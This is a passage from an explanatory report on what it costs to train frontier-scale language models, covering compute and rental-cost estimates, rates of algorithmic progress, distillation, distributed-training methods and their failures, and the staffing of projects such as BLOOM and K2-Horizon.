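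The excluded costs are harder to judge. If V3's final run used 12 to 23% of DeepSeek's research computing, as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek spent about $25 million to $45 million on research computing in total. The 5,000 hours of post-training also exclude the training of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. Post-training has become a bigger expense since then. MiniMax spent about $530,000 on reinforcement learning alone for its M1 model, running 512 H800s for three weeks.

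### Two models from 2026

For the largest K2-Horizon model, pre-training and mid-training together come to 17.0 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (23.6 × 10^9) × (17.0 × 10^12) ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The K2 Team used Nvidia H200s, which have the same peak 16-bit speed as the H800. At the 15 to 35% utilisation that Denain and Wu use, this much compute takes 1.9 million to 4.5 million chip-hours. With their prices, it costs about $3 million to $14 million.

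Two things could push the cost up. One is attention, which 6ND leaves out. It matters more here than in most models because the K2 Team lengthened the training passages from 8,192 tokens to more than 500,000 during mid-training. If every passage filled the available length, attention would bring the total to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The stages with the longest passages would account for about 40% of the compute added by attention, though they used under 2% of the tokens.

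The other is repeated work. When the training loss, a measure of prediction error, jumped and did not recover, the team went back to a saved checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* counts 40 times in pre-training when they had to go back further than the latest checkpoint. If each of these rollbacks had been as long as the longest in its phase of training, the team would have repeated about 36% of the run, but most were probably much shorter.

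The K2 Team describes its servers, each with eight H200s, but not how many of them it used for this model, so the estimate can't be checked directly against the hardware. It can be checked indirectly against the speeds of real training runs. At V3's speed, the K2-Horizon run would take about 2.0 million chip-hours, and at Apertus's speed about 2.3 million. Both figures are near the low end of the range, and at $2 per chip-hour the run would cost about $4 million to $5 million. It would take 40 to 47 days on a cluster the size of DeepSeek's.

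The second, larger example comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, and V4-Flash, with 13 billion and 32 trillion. DeepSeek opened its V3 report with a table of costs, but its account of V4's pre-training does not give the chip-hours used. In the table below, the compute for every model except GPT-4 is calculated with 6ND, and the costs of the last three are estimates based on Denain and Wu's ranges, not the developers' figures.

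| Model | Compute, in FLOP | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 57 million (A100) | $80 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 million (H800) | $5.6 million |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.9–4.5 million | $3–14 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.0–4.7 million | $3–14 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 7.8–18 million | $12–55 million |

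All of the newer models are better than GPT-4, so the table overstates the cost of matching it. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B is also better than GPT-4 and has only 3 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did its Qwen3 models, pre-training took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP and cost $0.8 million to $3.6 million. That would be between 20 and 100 times cheaper than GPT-4, though the token count is a guess and post-training would add to the cost.

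The price of using a model doesn't always follow the cost of training it. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* describes how little DeepSeek charges for V4. On very long texts, V4-Pro uses 27% as much compute per token as V3.2, a descendant of V3. But training V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as training V3, because V4-Pro has more active parameters and was trained on more than twice as many tokens.

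### Where the savings came from

At rental prices, V3's run cost about one fourteenth as much as GPT-4's. It needed 6.5 times less compute, and each chip-hour delivered 3.1 times as many operations. The chips also cost more to rent, $2.00 per hour instead of $1.40:

6.5 × 3.1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 14

Better chips and lower precision together cut the cost of each operation by a factor of about 2.2. Cottier and colleagues measured a yearly gain of 38% in performance per dollar, which would give a similar factor of 2.1 over the 2.3 years between the two runs. Most of the savings came from needing fewer operations.

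Lower precision helps because chips multiply shorter numbers faster, and because shorter numbers take up less memory and less time to send. DeepSeek trained V3 partly with 8-bit numbers instead of the then-usual 16-bit ones, and reported that it was the first to show this working on so large a model. According to Denain and Wu, the H800's peak speed at 8 bits is about 1.5 times its peak speed at 16 bits. Training in 8 bits isn't essential, though. The K2 Team did its main calculations in 16 bits and still trained its flagship with less compute than V3 took. V4 uses 4-bit numbers for the weights of its experts, but this doesn't speed up the arithmetic on existing chips.

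The mixture-of-experts design saves far more. The K2 Team trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion on the same 22 trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model has about one seventh as many active parameters, so by 6ND it took about one seventh of the compute. At the end of pre-training, it trailed the dense model by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard tests. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two models also differ in their attention layers, but it is unusually close.

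The effect of better data is difficult to separate from the effects of other changes to the method. Before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests, with about a third of the active parameters and twice as many training tokens. It scored 68.3 to V3.2's 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, but lost one programming test by 56.8 to 63.9. DeepSeek credits the improvement to the design, the data and the training method together.

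Some of the improvement in data comes from compute that 6ND leaves out. About 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's pre-training data are synthetic, meaning other models wrote or rewrote them. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a hypothetical generator with 20 billion active parameters would need 4 × 10^23 FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens, a sixth of the compute used to train the flagship. The team could reuse the text for several models, and anyone can now download it.

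### How fast are algorithms improving?

"Algorithmic progress" is researchers' term for the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, though most estimates also include gains from better data. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. Computing per dollar improves more slowly, by about 1.3 times a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

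The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, is that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates tend to be higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a similar method and found a median of about 10-fold, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold, but called the method quite unreliable.

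Estimating yearly progress from two models released close together can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a yearly efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews estimates of this rate, several of which he wrote or co-wrote. He settles on about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and says his answer might change from day to day.

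Experiments give lower results. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain a 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main inventions, which accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other inventions described in the literature added less than another factor of 10.

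Most of the missing gain turned out to depend on scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. This is a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP. If it holds, much of the measured progress came from using a few old inventions at larger scale. GPT-4 was already a Transformer, so the gain from switching to Transformers can't explain why it has become cheaper to match.

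In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach puts progress at about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same. This estimate excludes two of the main ways developers have saved compute, so it covers less than MIRI's analysis. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* criticises the apparent agreement on 3 to 4 times a year. One of the three figures it discusses comes from the falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, so it doesn't measure training.

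The rates can be tested on GPT-4 itself. It finished training in August 2022, about 4.3 years ago. The table shows what each rate would imply for matching it today, with the same prices and utilisation as before:

| Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed now, in FLOP | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3–16 million |
| 3 times | 1.9 × 10^23 | $0.2–1.1 million |
| 10 times | 1.1 × 10^21 | $1,300–6,000 |

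A rate of 10 times a year for the whole period is hard to believe. It would mean that training a GPT-4-class model takes one twenty-fifth of the compute that the K2 Team used to pre-train its smallest model. At 60 times a year, one modern chip could train a GPT-4-class model in about 20 minutes. The high rates may well be right for the first year or two after a new capability appears, but they can't have continued this long for GPT-4's capabilities. The estimate for Qwen 3.6 implies a rate of at least 2.6 times a year up to April 2026, and the true rate is higher because Qwen 3.6 is much better than GPT-4.

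Two real training runs show how the cost of matching GPT-2, a much smaller model, has fallen. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at the prices of the time. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained a model that matched GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests in about three hours, on one rented server with eight H100s, for about $73. The cost had fallen nearly 600-fold, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If hardware improved by 38% a year, everything else cut the cost by a factor of about 1.8 a year. That is close to the low estimates, as one would expect if the largest gains appear only at larger scale. Because GPT-2 took thousands of times less compute to train than GPT-4, this example shows how the price of a known result has fallen but doesn't establish what GPT-4 should cost.

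### Learning from a stronger model

A developer that is behind can also save compute through distillation, by training on a better model's answers. DeepSeek did this with R1 and several of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models, which range from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters:

| Model | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 94.3% | 62.1% |
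| Qwen 7B, distilled | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models kept most of the teacher's skill in mathematics but lost much more of its skill in science. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. By 6ND, one pass over that much text with the 32-billion-parameter model takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $900 to $4,300. The cost is this low only because Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the student and DeepSeek had paid to train the teacher.

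Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of tasks severalfold, but less than tenfold. Its evidence is thin. Olmo 3, for example, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but its developers made other changes besides distillation. Epoch AI would also be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities. Distilled models can be better at tests than at ordinary work. A leading company can also keep its best model private, so that others can't distill it. Reasoning in varied settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning as well as distillation.

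Distillation also makes algorithmic progress look faster than it is, because researchers normally count the student's compute and leave out the teacher's. The teacher's compute hardly matters to a developer who is catching up, as long as the teacher is available. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that in each generation, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that started it, and gives distillation as one reason.

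### Who can train one for a few million dollars?

The low figure applies to a developer that already knows what to do. DeepSeek had tested V3's attention design and its arrangement of experts in an earlier model, V2, and the cost reported for V3 excludes that work. The K2 Team chose its settings from small experiments. For example, to choose the batch size, which is the number of tokens processed between updates to the weights, it trained small models of three widths with two batch sizes each and tried nine learning rates for every combination. A newcomer can copy the settings that the team published, which may save a lot of money, but it will need new experiments if it changes the size of the model or the data.

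A published recipe doesn't prevent trouble during the run either. Near step 199,555 of the K2-Horizon flagship's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software kept returning to the latest checkpoint, and the loss kept jumping again at almost the same place. Going back a further 3,500 steps got the run past that point, but a new spike appeared about a thousand steps later. There the run restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times and moved on only after another, deeper rollback. The team had deliberately allowed these repeated restarts so that an engineer would notice the pattern and decide how far to go back.

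DeepSeek had no such problems with V3, but training V4 was seriously unstable, and rollbacks alone didn't stop the spikes from returning. DeepSeek found two techniques that worked, but said it didn't fully understand why. A budget for a first attempt at this scale should probably allow for at least one failed run, which would add several million dollars at these prices.

The price of $2 per hour is of little use to a developer that can't find about 2,000 connected chips for two months, and US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, "Money has never been the problem for us." He said the problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips.

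## How are thousands of chips made to work on one model?

DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, and OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 for GPT-4. In runs like these, all the chips work on the same update to the weights, and normally none can start the next update until the rest have finished. They have to exchange huge amounts of data during each update, and one broken chip can stop all the others.

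### Why one chip is not enough

GPT-4's reported 57 million chip-hours come to about 6,500 years on a single A100. An H100 is faster, but at 40% utilisation it would still need about 1,700 years:

2.15 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40) ≈ 5.4 × 10^10 seconds

Memory is the other obstacle. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, eight times as much as storing the finished model at 16-bit precision:

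| What the chips store | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, which shows how changing the weight would change the error | 2 |
| A 32-bit copy of the weight, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits | 4 |
| Two running averages of past gradients, which the optimiser uses to decide how far to move the weight | 8 |

By this count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 6.5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, enough for at most 5 billion parameters. Holding the model during training therefore takes at least 81 H100s, and more to hold the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

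### Ways to divide the work

The simplest way is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Before the weights change, the groups average their gradients, so every copy gets the same update. A group has to send one number per weight, but only once per step, and it can send the gradients of the last layers while it is still calculating those of the first. Data parallelism can therefore use slower links than the other methods.

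Plain data parallelism saves no memory, because every group of chips stores all the weights, gradients and optimiser data. The K2 Team used a version in which each chip keeps only a small share of these and collects the weights of one layer at a time from the other chips. This increases traffic between chips, because they have to collect the weights in both the forward and the backward pass.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. Each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and calculates part of every result. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the chips must combine their partial results after every one or two matrix multiplications, more often than in any other method.

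The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, represents each token by 6,144 numbers between layers, so the results for one passage of 8,192 tokens fill about 100 megabytes at 16 bits. If each of its 61 layers needs four exchanges, two in each direction, that makes about 25 gigabytes per passage. The K2 Team's servers have a network link of 400 gigabits per second for each chip, which would take half a second to carry this. The eight chips in a server need about 0.4 seconds for the arithmetic at 35% utilisation, so sending would take longer than calculating. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within one server, where Nvidia's much faster NVLink connects the chips.

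Pipeline parallelism gives consecutive layers to different servers. Each server passes its results on to the next, so data crosses the network only where one server's layers end and another's begin. The drawback is waiting: the last server has nothing to do until the first passage reaches it, and the first server has to wait for the backward pass to return. Software shortens the wait by feeding in many small pieces of the batch one after another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its models, gives the remaining idle time as a fraction of working time:

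idle time ÷ working time = (P − 1) ÷ (V × M)

P is the number of servers in the pipeline, M the number of pieces, and V the number of separate blocks of layers on each server. With 16 servers and 16 pieces, the idle time is 94% of the working time if each server has one block of layers, and 12% if it has eight smaller ones. But more blocks mean more handovers. The K2 Team used no pipeline, because on an earlier model the idle time had outweighed the memory the pipeline saved.

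Mixture-of-experts models also allow expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. In the largest K2-Horizon model, each of the eight chips in a server holds 24 of a layer's 192 experts. In every layer with experts, the chips send each token's numbers to the chips holding its experts, then collect the results. This happens about as often as the exchanges in tensor parallelism, so the K2 Team kept these exchanges inside the server too. Meta and the K2 Team also divided very long passages among chips, which is called context parallelism.

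### One training step

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, with eight-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). One step in the main part of the run went like this:

1. The software took 2,048 passages of 8,192 tokens, about 16.8 million tokens in all, and gave 16 passages to each of 128 groups. A group consisted of 16 servers, whose 128 chips together held one copy of the model.
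2. In each group, the first server took a passage through the first layers. Its eight chips each did part of every multiplication and kept combining their results. The server then handed the results to the second server and started on more text.
3. The last server compared the model's predictions with the actual next tokens, and the backward pass ran through the 16 servers in reverse order. Each chip added up its gradients over all 16 passages.
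4. Chips that held the same slice of the model in different groups combined their gradients. A slice was about 3.2 billion weights, which makes 12.7 gigabytes of gradients at 32 bits. Sending that much at 400 gigabits per second takes at least a quarter of a second, though the chips could do much of it during the backward pass.
5. The optimiser updated the weights, the chips passed on the new values, and the next step began.

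Such a step takes 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP by the formula 6ND. Meta measured about 400 × 10^12 FLOP per second on each chip, a utilisation of 41%, so a step lasted about six seconds. Utilisation was slightly higher, at 43%, when Meta used 8,192 chips. Meta kept the batch the same size when it doubled the number of chips, so each group had half as many passages.

### What goes wrong

During a 54-day stretch of this run, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance and setup changes. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Each chip was fairly reliable, with one unexpected interruption for every 5.8 years of chip time, but the run used 16,384 chips. Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. Software handled all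 but three interruptions without significant help from engineers, and the run spent over 90% of the time on useful training.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a later job at Meta that used about 32,000 chips. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 in the Llama run, partly because Meta removed malfunctioning chips sooner. Useful training time rose to 95–97%.

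Faults that don't stop the run are the hardest to track down. Numerical errors, including wrong results from chips that reported no problem, caused 37 interruptions in that job. Engineers traced all of them to seven servers, but each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights in a model with 2 trillion weights had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

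A slow chip can also hold up thousands of others while appearing to work normally. Midday heat slowed the chips in the Llama run, so its speed varied by 1 to 2% over the day. When tens of thousands of chips paused or restarted together, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts at once.

Small tests don't reveal all of these problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers with 504 chips, where slow storage held back training on 60 servers. The problem had not appeared in tests with two to four servers.

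### How checkpoints limit the loss

A checkpoint for resuming training contains the weights, the optimiser's data and the current position in the training text. After a failure, the software replaces the broken server if necessary, loads the last checkpoint onto all the chips and repeats the steps since then. Roughly, the share of time lost is:

share lost ≈ S ÷ I + (I ÷ 2 + R) ÷ F

S is the pause for each save, I is the time between saves, R is the time to restart, and F is the time between failures. The formula uses I ÷ 2 because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves.

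For Llama 3.1 405B, the 32-bit weights and the optimiser's data come to about 4.9 terabytes. Meta's storage could take in 2 terabytes per second, so saving them would take about 2.4 seconds. Assuming Meta saved every ten minutes and needed ten minutes to restart, it would lose about 8.5% of its time, which is consistent with the reported figure of over 90% useful time.

Restarting every chip after a failure stops being practical at about 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of this size has a failure every 18 minutes. Even with spare chips ready, a restart took up to ten minutes, partly because the chips had to set up their connections again. That step took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Ten-minute restarts would leave 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training, and some of that time would go to repeating lost steps. Meta's usual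 checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, would be far too infrequent, because the cluster would usually fail before the next save.

The 18-minute figure may be too low. At the per-chip failure rate of the 32,000-chip job, a 100,000-chip job would fail about every 50 minutes, and ten-minute restarts would leave 80% of the time for training.

Meta's solution was to restart only part of the cluster. The chips form 10 to 20 large groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and the others continue with a smaller batch. When the stopped group returns, it copies the current state directly from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero to the step in which it rejoins, so it ends that step with the same weights as the rest. In a test with 98,000 chips, this reduced the stall from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent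 on useful work from 44% to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant harm to the model, but they tested this on only 256 chips.

| Job at Meta | Chips | Time between failures | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | over 90% |
| Later job | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Restarting everything | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Restarting one group | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

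Many failures don't require new hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which restarting on the same chips was enough for 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and another, of 256 chips, in which it was enough for 73%. These rates differ so much that a developer would need to measure the rate on its own cluster. On the 504-chip cluster, only 4 of 12 series of automatic retries succeeded, and manual recovery succeeded even less often, 12.5% of the time.

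### Training across several data centres

A cluster of 100,000 chips takes up more than one building. Signals between chips in Meta's clusters take about 30 times as long across buildings as within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one building and sends only the gradients between buildings.

Microsoft has connected sites much further apart. Its data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles from each other, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that lets them train models together. Microsoft connected them because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025).

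Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run on about 3.7 million chips, spread over 23 sites near power plants in the eastern United States and connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. In about 100 days, the chips would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, over 2,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's final run, to train a model with 72 trillion parameters.

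Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens then takes 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI allows up to 5% extra for exchanging gradients, or about a quarter of a second. With links of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, the exchange would just fit:

(72 × 10^12 weights × 16 bits) ÷ (6 × 10^15 bits per second) + 0.024 seconds ≈ 0.22 seconds

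The 0.024 seconds is the time light needs to travel through the fibre. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Even if the chips did nothing during the exchanges, the run would take only five days longer.

There are partial precedents for splitting training across sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the approach on a model with 340 billion parameters, in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single sites as long as they can get the power, because a network of sites adds permits, engineering work and more things that can fail. Its calculation also makes the big assumption that coordination within each site is solved. At the Llama run's rate, a run on 3.7 million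 chips would be interrupted about every 50 seconds.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In April 2026, Google DeepMind published a method for training through such frequent failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that all copies of the model agree after every step. The method builds on DiLoCo, which was designed for slow links.

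The chips form several groups called "learners", eight in most of the experiments, and each learner trains its own copy of the model on its own data without waiting for the others. The software divides the weights into 24 fragments. At every step, it merges the learners' versions of one fragment, so each fragment is merged once every 24 steps. It sends the result back to the learners about two steps later. Learners that have processed more text have more influence on the merged result. If a learner breaks down, the software merges the remaining versions, and the learner later catches up by copying a healthy one.

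The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year. Ordinary data parallelism spent 27% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for a version that can continue with fewer chips and 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners. The assumed failure rate is almost six times that of the Llama run, so the real advantage would probably be smaller. At Llama's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 do in the simulation. In simulated clusters of about that size, the version that can continue with fewer chips spent 80 to 88% of the time on useful work, and Decoupled DiLoCo spent 96 to 98%.

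The method also needs much less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198 for a simulated run across eight data centres. The simulated model had only 5 billion parameters, according to the underlying paper. In a real test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with ordinary synchronisation. But the researchers call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning to use ordinary synchronisation would arrange faster links first.

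Models trained this way performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, averaging 64.1% on one set of tests compared with 64.4%. The largest model in these quality comparisons had 9 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the result holds for a frontier model.

### Where data movement sets a limit

Adding chips to a run of fixed length leaves each chip with less arithmetic to do between data exchanges, until the exchanges take longer than the arithmetic. For a three-month run with the hardware and methods of around 2024, Epoch AI puts that point at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times the scale of GPT-4. A developer could go beyond it by accepting lower utilisation, but only up to a "latency wall" at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

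The wall exists because updates have to happen one after another. Suppose a dense model has N parameters and trains on 20N tokens, a common rule of thumb, in batches of B tokens. It then needs 20N ÷ B updates. With tensor parallelism, each update takes at least four exchanges per layer, and no exchange can be quicker than the network's delay, t. If the model has L layers and the run must finish in time T, then:

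N ≤ (T × B) ÷ (80 × L × t)

Assuming three months of training, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, N is about 400 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, by the formula 6ND.

The most uncertain input is the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer updates and more arithmetic between exchanges, but beyond some size they improve the model very little. In its main estimate, Epoch AI assumes the batch can grow with the cube root of the number of parameters. If it can grow as fast as a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues suggests, utilisation starts to fall at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28.

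The 10-gigawatt plan depends on this, because its 5 × 10^28 FLOP is above the lower limit. The plan's batch of 1.1 billion tokens comes from extrapolating earlier results and is far larger than the 63 million DeepSeek used for V3. The K2 Team considered a batch of 67 million tokens for its largest model but chose 34 million, after halving the batch in small experiments mostly gave slightly better results.

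Based on the growth of training runs up to 2024, Epoch AI expected developers to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in about three years. Progress has been slower. Josh You did not expect a run of 10^27 FLOP, a twentieth of that size, before 2027.

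## How many people and institutions does it take?

Two recent developers outside the big AI companies each credited about 100 people for their models, and at one of them only 13 core members handled pre-training. OpenAI credited nearly three times as many people for GPT-4. Universities, non-profits and public computing centres can therefore staff such a project, but they also need a long block of chip time, engineers who can keep a large run going, data they may legally use, and a way to make decisions on time.

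### Counting contributors

| Model | Year | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 284 |
| Gemini | 2023 | 941 |
| Apertus | 2025 | 102 |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | about 94 |

The first three counts come from Cottier and colleagues. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of contributors grew 11-fold, and the amortised hardware cost of development grew from $4 million to $90 million. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 core team members, 70 contributors, 12 advisers and 3 leads for the Swiss consortium's model.

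Contributor lists overstate full-time staff because many contributors gave a project only part of their time. Cottier and colleagues use a median of 20% of full time per person, which makes GPT-4's list equivalent to 57 full-time staff, with a range of 14 to 227. They assume only about 1% for 428 of the people on Gemini's list, equivalent to about four full-time staff.

The lists also leave people out. Developers that rent chips don't usually credit the cloud company's engineers. By contrast, 13 of the 70 Apertus contributors worked at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which ran the machine. The Apertus team built its training software on Nvidia's, and the K2 Team trained on trillions of tokens generated by other developers' models. Without that work, both teams would have needed more people.

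### Who does what

*K2-Horizon* lists 77 core contributors to six models, many of them in more than one area of work. One of the project's two leaders appears under six headings.

| Area | Core contributors | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data for all stages of training | 35 | Collecting and filtering text, generating synthetic text, writing practice tasks |
| Pre-training and its infrastructure | 13 | Choosing the settings, writing the training software, keeping the run going |
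| Post-training and its infrastructure | 17 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, merging models |
| Evaluation | 20 | Building and running tests |

Smaller groups made the finished models run faster and managed the project.

Data work is easy to divide among people. One person can prepare mathematics problems while another filters web pages, and neither has to know how chips exchange gradients. Pre-training is harder to divide because it is a single job on shared software, and one person's mistake can stop thousands of chips.

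Open model projects can draw many outside contributors, but few of them work on the training itself. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 such projects. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a project started by Cohere's non-profit arm to cover 101 languages. Volunteers for Bielik, a Polish model, gave over 60,000 answers in surveys about toxic text, but a small internal team did most of the training. One team member told the interviewers that Poland had few other experts at that level. Professionals elsewhere use the training software published by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, but outsiders rarely contribute code to it because few have the expertise. The interviewers found even less open collaboration in post-training.

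### BLOOM and its thousand volunteers

The best-documented attempt to build a large model with volunteers is BigScience, which began in early 2021. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the public bodies behind the French supercomputer Jean Zay planned a multilingual model about the size of GPT-3 and opened the project to researchers everywhere. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) report in *BigScience* that more than 1,200 people registered. The organisers could identify 365 of them, living in 38 countries, who contributed directly to the published results.

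*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of a 176-billion-parameter model of the same name. A French public grant covered the chip time. The final run took about three and a half months on 384 A100s and used 1.08 million chip-hours. One or two chips failed each week, and four spare servers were on hand to replace any that broke.

The participants split into 30 working groups on subjects such as data, model design, evaluation and law. They aimed for consensus. Before moving on, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone who was affected by a decision or had relevant expertise. The group chairs held a call every two weeks. Most other discussion was in writing because the participants lived in so many time zones.

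This process didn't fit well with a supercomputer that was available only at certain times. Ideally, the data groups would have decided how to govern the data, then found sources, then prepared and analysed the text. Instead, they had to do much of this at the same time because of the date of the training run. Akiki and colleagues report that Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to a problem when the groups needed a decision by a deadline. They doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help.

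Hugging Face also had more power than the consensus rule suggests. Linåker and colleagues found that 12 to 45 people worked full-time on the project, that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and that its chief science officer had the final say. An EleutherAI developer told them that "committees are very inefficient ways to reach consensus". Twenty-four participants answered a survey at the end, and their most common wishes included more steering and more funding.

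BigScience had no legal entity of its own, which made it easy for researchers to join without their employers' formal approval. But it also meant the project couldn't pay contributors or buy data licences. The volunteers had to fit the work around their jobs.

Akiki and colleagues say that BigScience, the 1,200-person project that trained BLOOM, could have trained a multilingual model with only some of its modelling groups, its engineering group and a few people to filter an existing collection of text. The others joined because the project had wider aims. It aimed to have speakers of many languages, lawyers and social scientists help decide what went into the model, and it produced at least 16 research papers besides the model and its data.

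BLOOM came out in July 2022, two years after GPT-3, with almost the same number of parameters, so the project was about two years behind the leading company in scale. Pre-training on 366 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, by the 6ND estimate (six FLOP per parameter per token). OpenAI finished training GPT-4 a month after BLOOM's release, using about 55 times as much compute, and the gap widened when it released GPT-4 within a year. Le Scao and colleagues call BLOOM's results competitive on a wide variety of tests, and fine-tuning improved them.

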